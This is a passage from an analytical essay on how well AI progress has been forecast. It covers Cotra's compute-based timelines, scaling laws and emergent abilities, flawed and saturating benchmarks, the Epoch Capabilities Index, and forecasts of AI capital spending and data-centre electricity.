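Without Cotra's adjustment, the date would have been 2043, still later than most current estimates. Better data would have helped more, but the data were very uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the image-recognition halving time, 4 to 25 months, would put the simplified model's date anywhere between about 2030 and 2048, so uncertainty in this one input covers almost the whole range that Alexander gives for current opinion.

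People still disagree about the speed of algorithmic progress, partly because they measure different things. One analysis implied that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 16- to 26-fold a year. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought this overstated "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in the cost of matching what an earlier model had already done, but he also thought threefold a year was too low. Analyses based on pre-training alone miss the gains from post-training and from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's answers.

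Neither figure directly measures what Cotra asked about, which was how quickly better methods would bring a new ability within reach. A company can copy an existing ability cheaply by distillation, but only after someone has built the larger model. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on how much AI is speeding up AI research, guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress. By Epoch AI's numbers the share is only 46%, because algorithms contribute 0.48 of the 1.03 orders of magnitude gained each year. For the share to be 60%, with compute growing 3.6-fold a year and accounting for the rest, algorithms would have to improve almost sevenfold a year.

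Algorithmic progress may also not act as a multiplier on compute. Effective compute calculations assume that a better algorithm makes every FLOP more useful by the same factor at any scale. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, does better than its predecessors with large amounts of compute and worse with small amounts. Some adjustments help one family of models but don't carry over to the next. When the multiplier differs between small and large models, efficiency gains measured on small models are a poor guide to how the next large one will perform.

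Reasoning models raise the same difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had argued in reply to Cotra that new methods would arrive that would not fit a trend of steady algorithmic progress. Alexander thinks that no such shift has happened, and that the jump from reasoning models is too small to matter against twelve orders of magnitude. One critic of his review disagrees, because GPT-5 improved on earlier models without the hundredfold increase in training compute that had separated previous generations. A defender of Cotra could keep the framework by counting the improvement as a burst of algorithmic progress, but then "algorithmic progress" would mean any improvement that compute can't explain, and a forecaster can't extrapolate that with much confidence.

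### The corrected date also needed a new requirement

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. This is the best evidence that the method was sound and only an input was wrong, but Crox changed two inputs. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about twelvefold a year, although he modelled this conservatively, and that alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which alone moved it to 2032. Together the changes gave late 2028 in the interactive model, and he settled on about 2030 overall.

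The requirement fell by 3.7 orders of magnitude. At the original growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the formula gives a date about nine years earlier, and Crox's model gave one eight years earlier. So about half of the correction is unrelated to algorithmic progress.

To estimate the new requirement, he started from the effective compute of late-2024 systems, about 10²⁷ FLOP, guessed that they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. He described the 2.5% as hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. In his aggressive scenario, which started from 10% and assumed a smaller gap, AI could do every task by the end of 2026. In his conservative one, which started from 1% and assumed a larger gap and slower growth, that happened around 2035. Because the growth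 rates also differed, the requirement explains only part of the nine-year range.

This approach at least starts from something observable. The AI Futures Project similarly stated the requirement as a time horizon. Alexander reports that its members thought AI would seriously speed up its own development at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. If that means between 80 and 500 working hours, the range spans 2.6 doublings, which would take about eight months at the recent pace of one doubling every 97 days, or eighteen months at METR's older pace of 207 days. An uncertainty of a year or so is far smaller than Cotra's. But this estimate assumes that METR's hours are equivalent to hours of real work, and Alexander warns that they may not be.

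### Scaling laws predict the error rate on text

Forecasters who want to predict test scores instead of transformative AI can use scaling laws, which are among the most reliable regularities in the field. A typical one has the form

loss = *L*₀ + *a* × (compute)^−*b*,

where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, *L*₀ is the part that no amount of training removes, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to small models. The exponent is small. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the part of the loss that training can remove. Researchers can therefore train several small models, fit the curve and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying for it.

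The loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower it by getting better at grammar, spelling, football facts or algebra proofs, and the average doesn't show which. Nobody has a general formula for the loss at which a model will start to solve a particular kind of problem.

Many tests also give credit only if every step is right, so a gradual improvement in skill produces a sudden rise in the score. Suppose a problem takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 35% of such problems, rising to 60% at 95% per step and 90% at 99%. On fifty-step problems, the same per-step accuracies give scores of 0.5%, 8% and 61%. Scores on longer tasks therefore rise later and more abruptly, even though the underlying skill improves at the same rate.

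Three-digit addition is a well-known example. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described how versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got such sums right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model with 175 billion got 80% right. The loss fell smoothly over the same range. They concluded that developers could predict a large model's general performance quite well but not which specific abilities it would have.

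Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from how researchers score the test. When they gave partial credit for sums with most digits right, GPT-3's improvement became smooth. More than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved one of two all-or-nothing measures.

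That helps a forecaster who can choose the measure, but it helps little with questions about usefulness, because a program that is almost right often doesn't run and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The smooth measure can show that an ability is developing, but to predict when the strict score will rise, the forecaster still has to know how accurate each step must be.

### The same error in compute, five different errors in the score

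Most test scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. Plotting the score against the logarithm of effective compute usually gives something close to

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*k*(*x* − *m*)),

where *x* is the logarithm, *m* is the point at which the score reaches 50%, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. On this curve, each extra unit of *x* multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same amount. Suppose the score on one test climbs from 10% to 90% over two orders of magnitude and on a sharper test over one. A developer then uses 3.2 times as much effective compute as expected, an error of half an order of magnitude.

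| Forecast score | Actual score, gradual test | Actual score, sharp test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 92% | 97% |
| 95% | 98% | 99% |

The error in compute is the same in every row, equal to about six months of growth at the recent pace, but the error in the score ranges from three points to 49. Forecasters who are equally wrong about compute can therefore appear very accurate or very inaccurate about scores, depending on where the test was on its curve. They can't know the curve's midpoint or steepness until several models have scored well above zero.

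Hypermind's forecasters had this problem with the MATH test in 2022. They expected the best model to score 12.7%, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, so the odds of a right answer were seven times what they expected. On the gradual curve above, that corresponds to about 7.6 times more effective compute than expected, or ten months of growth. This is a large miss, but a much more ordinary one than it looks from the scores. Part of Minerva's result also came from training on technical writing, so even a perfect compute forecast would have missed one of the causes.

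### How well compute predicts scores in practice

Owen (2024) measured the errors in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* He took results from eleven model families covering five orders of magnitude of compute, fitted curves to the smaller models, and predicted the scores of models trained with ten times more compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. Averaging removes much of the error because some tasks improve earlier than expected and others later.

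A tenfold increase is about a year and a half of growth in training compute at Epoch AI's historical rate, so the exercise resembles a forecast one to two years ahead. But it is easier than real forecasting, because Owen knew how much compute each model had used and was predicting the scores of models that already existed. Even with a perfect compute forecast, an error of 18 points on an individual task remains.

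In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of about 100 public models and found that a few underlying measures of general ability accounted for most of the differences between them. Families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. After estimating each family's efficiency, the researchers could use weaker models to predict scores fairly well on tests where performance had seemed to jump. But a forecaster needs to know the efficiency of a family that doesn't exist yet, which again requires forecasting algorithmic progress.

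The scoring of multiple-choice tests also makes capability harder to forecast from compute. In a 2024 study of five model families and twelve tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that results became less closely related to compute with each step from a model's raw probabilities to its final score. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one. Its score therefore also depends on how much probability it gives each wrong answer, which doesn't change regularly with compute.

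Compute is also a loose predictor of capability among the strongest models. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used an estimated thirteen times as much training compute as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month. A forecaster who knew only those two figures would have expected a year or more of progress between the models, but they competed directly, and Anthropic's was arguably the best for programming that month. Epoch AI still regards more compute as what fundamentally allows AI to advance. The record over several years and many tests supports this, but compute is a much weaker guide to what a particular company's next model will be able to do.

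### Can a wrong number simply be corrected?

Astral Codex Ten draws an encouraging lesson from Cotra's miss. Her critics mostly attacked her for using odd biological comparisons or for assuming that AI would keep improving with compute, but she was right about compute. Her estimate of the growth in algorithmic progress was wrong, and anyone who corrected it would have had a valuable forecast years before most people took the subject seriously. People can find and replace a bad parameter in an explicit model, which they can't do with a hunch.

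Several people found the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that Cotra's complicated model depended on one or two loosely justified numbers, although he thought the important one was Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had two more years of data than Cotra and predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also criticised her for giving inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress a single fixed value instead of a range, which made the model too confident. Hadshar reports that the model gave only about an 8% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030.

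A commenter at Astral Codex Ten objected that Cotra might have adjusted some other input, without any intent to deceive, if the correct algorithmic rate had produced a date that sounded absurd in 2020. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, because the Hernandez and Brown paper was nearly the only evidence available. The commenter answered that her 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040, listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none was simply a faster algorithmic rate. The model therefore had enough adjustable parts that reasonable versions of it could have given considerably earlier dates all along. As the commenter said, this doesn't show that social pressure influenced Cotra.

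Cotra's defenders saw her model as a tool for informing views about timelines, and never claimed that it settled the date. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her original report to show that she meant it that way. Yudkowsky thought the approach would mislead people, and argued that AI would arrive sooner because researchers would find a new method if the existing one was slow. Alexander credits him with being right about the direction, although the fast progress came from the existing method.

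A parameter is easier to correct if people can observe it often. Researchers get new evidence about algorithmic progress from every model whose compute they can estimate, so a mistake as large as Cotra's should show up within two or three years. They can observe the requirement for transformative AI only once, when someone meets it. Crox's version allows some earlier checks because it predicts that AI will be able to automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, more than 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. If the share in 2026 were still 10%, a forecaster could raise the requirement then, provided people could agree on how to measure the share.

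## Are capabilities hard to forecast, or hard to measure?

Some of the errors in capability forecasts may come from the tests rather than the forecasters. People can compare spending in 2020 and 2030 by adjusting for inflation, but test scores don't stay comparable for that long. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so close to full marks that the test can no longer distinguish them.

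Investment and compute are also hard to measure. Estimates of AI investment in 2026 run from $650 billion to $1 trillion depending on what counts as AI, and most developers no longer disclose training compute. Flaws in capability tests can therefore explain why capability forecasts did worse only if they are large enough, and in the right direction, to account for the misses.

### Faulty questions and changing tests

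SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected programs that worked.

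The roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the set. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and *AI 2027* forecast 85% for mid-2025, so both may have predicted an impossible score. The survey question resolved at 80.9%, which would then be close to the maximum.

Epoch AI doubts that flawed problems held scores down to about 80%. Other analyses put the error rate at 5–10%, and models have together solved 87% of the problems, so they must have solved at least 17 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which might explain how they passed tests that reject working programs. The flaws could account for much of the forecast miss on this test, but nobody knows the true ceiling. In *Separating signal from noise in coding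 evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a possible replacement, are also broken.

Errors in a test can also make a forecast look better than it was. The survey's best forecast, on FrontierMath, was almost exact. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version of the test that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. A wrong answer key usually marks a right answer as wrong, so the true score for 2025 may have been higher and the forecast too low. The Chinese AI news site QbitAI reported in September that the best score on the corrected version's hardest tier had reached 97.6%, compared with about 5% on the original version in July 2025, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

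Sometimes a test keeps its name while its content changes. The survey's outcome for OSWorld was 72.6% at the end of 2025. About nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% for the new model on OSWorld 2.0. The two tests are different and the match is a coincidence, so plotting both scores on one chart would wrongly suggest that computer use had not improved.

A model's score depends on the test setup as well as the questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the test to the model and tracks its progress, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats 62.7% as the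 figure to compare with other models. The best score in March had been about 0.5%, so a forecast of 60% for September would have been either excellent or far too low, depending on the harness, which few forecasters would have thought to specify.

METR's time horizons have been hard both to forecast and to measure. METR's estimate of the speed of progress rose sharply in January 2026, when it dropped flawed tasks and added longer ones. The March correction, which cut time horizons by up to 20%, mattered less because a cut of that size equals only about a month of progress at the recent pace.

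A bigger problem is the ceiling on what METR can measure, since it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and at the recent pace the best model would have passed 16 hours about 40 days later. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, the next model to set a record, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so nobody can now check whether the trend in 50% horizons has continued.

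### Bad tests can't explain the largest misses

Faulty benchmark questions lower models' scores. Panels mostly forecast scores that were too low, so correcting the questions would usually make the forecast errors larger. This is true of both the 2022 MATH contest and the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast.

Contamination, when test questions appear in a model's training data, has the opposite effect and can raise scores. Epoch AI warns that MATH is particularly at risk because developers often train models on mathematical text that may overlap with it. Contamination could have raised the 2022 result, but to explain the miss it would have had to account for most of the 38 points by which the result beat the forecast.

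METR's record is similar. Its long-run trend was about thirteen months behind, and the March correction changes that by only one month. Measurement error is a good explanation for SWE-bench Verified but a poor one for MATH or time horizons.

### Dates for AGI depend on what counts

Forecasts of human-level AI have no scores to correct, because forecasters disagree about what they are waiting for.

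| Who forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, around the end of 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel agrees | 2050, if before 2100 |
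| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |

Wording explains some of the spread, most clearly in the two answers from the 2023 researchers. But the AI Digest respondents and the researchers answered nearly the same question, and their medians are 17 years apart, so a lot of the disagreement would remain even with a shared definition.

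Easier definitions also don't always get earlier forecast dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than one covering every task, but its experts gave a later date than the 2023 researchers did.

A vague definition also makes a forecast hard to resolve. Even after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The 2022 tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists is easier to settle, but the answer depends on one person's opinion.

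### How 41 tests become one scale

Epoch AI has tried to solve the problem of short-lived tests with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the work as "just an early attempt". Epoch AI controls the index.

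The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. The index gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*α*(*C* − *D*)).

This is the same S-shaped curve that scores follow as compute grows, except that capability replaces the logarithm of compute, and the test's difficulty is the level of capability at which the score reaches 50%.

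Nobody can observe *C*, *D* or *α* directly, so Epoch AI estimates them all at once by finding the values that best reproduce models' actual scores. Models that took several tests show how the tests compare in difficulty. If the same ten models score 80% on one test and 30% on another, the second test must be harder, and a model that took only the hard test can then be compared with one that took only the easy test. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little.

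Epoch AI then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so if the index rises in a straight line over time, that trend isn't built into the method.

Epoch AI's estimates change when it adds new results. It put GPT-5.2 at 152.0 using data up to December 2025 and at 153.3 using data up to September 2026, a difference equal to about a month of progress. In November 2026 it also changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better.

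### A line fitted in 2025 worked, and a line fitted in 2024 failed

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. An earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used data up to December 2025 and found a rise of 15.5 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.3 before.

The table extends trend lines that a forecaster could have drawn at different times. The rows that start from record-setting models use ordinary straight-line fits to the scores as Epoch AI estimated them in September 2026. Each of the other rows projects one of Epoch AI's published rates forward from the record at the time.

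| Basis of the line | Points a year | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records from March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | August 2025 | 131 | 150 |
| Rate before April 2024, from that month's record | 8.3 | August 2025 | 138 | 150 |
| Records from September 2024 to August 2025 | 14.0 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 |
| Records from September 2024 to August 2025 | 14.0 | September 2026 | 165.4 | 166 |
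| Rate measured in December 2025, from November's record | 15.5 | June 2026 | 162.6 | 162.5 |
| Rate measured in December 2025, from November's record | 15.5 | September 2026 | 166.2 | 166 |

The September 2026 outcome is GPT-6 Astra's score in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The line drawn in August 2025 was less than a point too low, or less than a month of progress. Its largest error along the way was 2.3 points, in October 2025. Fitting a line to the scores available in December 2025, instead of starting from the latest record, gives about 161 for June, roughly a month behind.

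The lines drawn in 2024 rose much too slowly. The slowest would not have reached 150 until about 2033, but it rests on only five models, four of them released within four months, so a careful forecaster would not have trusted it. The line based on a longer history was still almost a year and a half late.

The good forecasts also depended on ignoring all data from before September 2024. That choice looks obvious now, but in August 2025 it meant relying on six models and eleven months of data. Averaging the old and new trends would have produced a forecast that was too low.

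Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this kind of choice more formally. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each series, measured how well each predicted the later part, then added another model and repeated the test. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so the researchers couldn't determine a precise growth rate. These curves give similar forecasts one year ahead but different ones five years ahead, and one of them goes to infinity on a finite date.

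Forecasters also need to know why the pace changed, since the cause affects whether it will change again. Epoch AI links the break to reasoning models, but its 90% range for the date of the break ended in August 2024, a few weeks before the first one came out. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, points out that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. Another, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that the acceleration in both the index and METR's horizons may be a shared artefact of measurement, because people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do.

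Compute trends break too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023. The largest known training run stopped following its trend after July 2025, just as the index of combined test scores was following its own trend most closely. From mid-2025 to late 2026, the best score on that index was at least as easy to forecast as the size of the largest training run. That is only one good year for the index, though, and the training trend held for much longer before it broke.

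### What a point is worth

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index's scale as arbitrary and compares it to IQ. More generally, the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that it is usually wrong to call a model with an ability of 1.8 twice as able as one with 0.9. Ratio error, the natural way to grade a spending forecast, therefore makes no sense for the index, and only date error does.

Scores on individual tests give a better idea. These scores come from an older edition of the index and differ slightly from the current values.

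| Model | Index | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition maths (mock AIME) | Very hard maths (FrontierMath) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3, April 2025 | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

How much a one-point gain on the index raises a model's score depends on the test. On ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle test with a steep slope, a gain of about 13 points takes a model from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, the same improvement takes about 35 points. If the index rises 14 points a year, the successor to a model that scores 50% on both tests today would score 95% on ARC-AGI and 75% on WeirdML a year from now. An accurate forecast of the index therefore gives a usable forecast for an existing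 test whose difficulty and slope Epoch AI has already estimated, but not for a test that doesn't exist yet.

Converting a benchmark score into a capability index becomes less precise near full marks. In a toy model from the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an index of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95% implies 176, give or take 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier, but its index is only 166. Specialisation probably explains part of the gap, since Epoch AI found that Astra leads on maths but not on software engineering, a difference that a single index can't show.

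### From the index to useful work

When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 141.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0, so by that rule the horizon should have doubled 2.6 times, from one hour to about six. METR measured twelve hours. A forecaster who used this rule and knew both index scores in advance would still have underestimated the horizon by a factor of two, or about three months of progress, which is several times the error in forecasting the index itself.

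Paid work is further away. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard a client would accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports these results:

| Model | Epoch's index | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
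| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |

The model in the middle of Epoch's index completed the fewest projects. Fable 5 scored less than four points higher on the index but completed two and a half times as many projects. The best agent scored 2.5% when the Center for AI Safety released the test, and scores have risen since then partly because the software around the models has improved. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

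Epoch AI offers a reason why progress on tests might not match progress on real work. Progress sped up after 2024 mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, although WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If developers improve models fastest on tasks they can check, the index may rise steadily while performance on less checkable work lags.

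Measuring people and models on the same scale doesn't settle when AI will match people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, splits the index into four abilities because a single one couldn't rank humans and models together. By this measure, models have passed every group of people on scientific knowledge, roughly matched skilled generalists at acting as agents, and still trail experts at solving unfamiliar problems. If the trends continue in a straight line, models will pass the top groups on unfamiliar problems in 2027 and 2028, but four of the ten runs of the calculation reached a different answer, which shifts those dates by anywhere from a few months to years.

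The index therefore makes test scores about as easy to forecast as compute over a year or so, if the pace doesn't change. Most of the uncertainty is in how those scores translate into work. In 2025 the index rose about 12 points, close to its trend, but the AI Digest respondents still underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Epoch AI thinks they did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Revenue has a long enough record to plot, but the Remote Labor Index has only a handful of results so far, too few to show whether useful work follows a trend at all.

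## How far should current forecasts be trusted?

As of December 2026, forecasts range from next year's capex to human-level AI in 2050. Nobody can grade them yet, but the errors of the past six years suggest four questions to ask about each one. Have companies already committed the money? How many steps in the forecast depend on something nobody has observed, such as how much effective compute it takes to automate a researcher's job? Will the outcome still be measurable on the due date? How accurate were similar forecasts over a similar time span?

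| Forecast | Money committed? | Steps nobody has observed | Measure that will still work? | Record over this time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2027: $1.04 trillion | mostly | none | yes, company accounts | too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, three years running |
| OpenAI's compute spending to the end of 2030: $856 billion | about 70% under contract, but OpenAI has to raise part of the money | whether revenue will grow tenfold | partly, while OpenAI stays private | no five-year forecast has come due; its forecasts of 2026 losses were far too low |
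| Data centres' share of US electricity in 2030: 8–18% | partly, through orders for turbines and grid connections | none | yes, except for power they generate on site | inside the range after one year |
| Largest training run in 2030: about 10²⁹ FLOP | no | whether developers will want single runs that large | no, developers rarely publish the figure | the trend held from 2020 to mid-2025, then the known record fell behind |
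| OpenAI's automated AI researcher: March 2028 | mostly | what the compute will buy; whether skill at set tasks becomes skill at research | OpenAI is its own judge | executives' dates were mostly too early |
| Eli Lifland's superhuman AI researcher: 2027 | mostly | the same two | METR's current tasks stop at 16 hours | his group's 2025 scenario ran ahead of events |
| Metaculus's first general AI system: October 2032 | only for the first few years | the same two, and robotics | written criteria, but old tests may no longer mean much | no forecast this long has come due |
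| Forecasting Research Institute's experts on AGI: 2050 | no | the same two, and cost, across every mainly non-physical occupation | a vote of the panel | none due; the panel's nearer forecasts of test scores were too low |

The electricity row extends the Department of Energy's forecast for 2028 to 2030 at the same growth rates. The other figures are the latest available, though the Metaculus figure is from July.

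### A trillion dollars in 2027

Analysts' consensus for the four companies' capex next year is $1.04 trillion, according to the investment bank Jefferies, whose report is covered in The Tribune's *AI investment cycle may have peaked, Jefferies warns* (2026). Forecasts with a wider scope are higher. The market researcher TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion from nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). The research firm Gartner expects $2.4 trillion of spending on all AI infrastructure (Asianet Newsable, *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*, 2026).

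If the consensus is as far below the outcome as in the past three years, the four companies will spend $1.35–1.46 trillion in 2027. That estimate is probably too high, because analysts have already corrected part of their error. In late 2025 they expected growth of about 25% in 2026, and they now expect 42% in 2027. To exceed the forecast by a factor of 1.4 again, the companies would have to double their spending in a year.

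Forecasters who follow the hardware are still raising their forecasts. TrendForce has raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, and SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion, more than three times its 2026 figure, according to Finance.ua. But PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months.

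The fund manager Stephanie Link has lowered her estimate of data centre spending up to 2030 from $7 trillion to $3–4 trillion, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026). That is $0.75–1 trillion a year over four years, little or no more than the four big companies alone are spending in 2026. Yet the firms that rent out computing power see few signs of weak demand. CoreWeave is "largely sold out through 2027", and its prices for older chips rose 30–50% in one quarter. Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. Both companies have reason to sound optimistic, because they have capacity to sell and investors to reassure, but higher renewal prices are harder to fake than optimistic statements.

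### How much spending would survive without outside money?

In their latest quarter, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated, and PYMNTS found that only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover its spending. The cash comes largely from older businesses, some of which are slowing. Google's sales of search and other advertising grew at their slowest pace in five quarters, and Amazon's online stores grew just 2%, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

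The credit-rating firm Moody's expects those five companies and CoreWeave to spend $800 billion in 2026, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). In the year to June they generated $644 billion after paying dividends. If that amount didn't grow and lenders and shareholders stopped providing money, the companies would have to cut spending by roughly a fifth from its 2026 level.

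Bank of America is more optimistic about how much the companies can pay for themselves. It forecasts hyperscaler capex of up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and a shortfall of about $163 billion, according to the Italian site LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), which implies that the companies could fund about $1 trillion. If outside finance stopped completely, spending would therefore be between $640 billion and $1 trillion. Spending at the lower end would be a bad miss for the forecasts, but a much smaller one than the usual errors in dates for human-level AI.

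Moody's expects higher borrowing costs to hurt smaller cloud providers and AI developers most, because they depend on outside money. According to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, the Bank of England has noticed some private credit funds becoming more selective about data centre deals, and warns that trouble at one firm can make similar projects harder to finance. A credit shock would affect total spending more than a delay at a single site, which barely changes it, because many sites would be delayed at once.

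The five largest companies have $2.8 trillion of commitments that Moody's mostly leaves out of its debt calculations, including $1 trillion of data centre leases that haven't started yet. These contracts support spending in 2027 even if executives lose enthusiasm, but they also leave the companies less room to borrow for anything new, which makes a sharp slowdown in 2028 or 2029 more plausible. JPMorgan expects AI capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off. Analysts have wrongly predicted a plateau before, although at the time the companies were paying for much more of the construction out of earnings.

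### Money that buys less compute

Shortages can raise prices enough for a spending forecast to prove right even if buyers get less compute than forecast. Buyers have already reserved nearly all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028, according to Moody's figures in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81% in 2027 and attributes part of the rise to higher memory prices.

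AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. If that continued, 42% more spending would buy 2.1 times as much computing power. If higher prices cancelled the gain, it would buy only 1.4 times as much. The capex forecast would look equally accurate in both cases.

Power limits also affect the electricity forecast. Grid connections can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. The wait for the largest gas turbines is up to six years, so a company that orders one now may not have it before 2032. Forecasters can therefore estimate much of the limit on 2030 supply from today's orders, and the top of the 8–18% range looks doubtful. Some American developers plan to generate their own electricity, which may help their projects open sooner but makes the forecast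 harder to check, because estimates such as S&P's 22% growth in 2025 cover only power from the grid.

### OpenAI's bill to 2030

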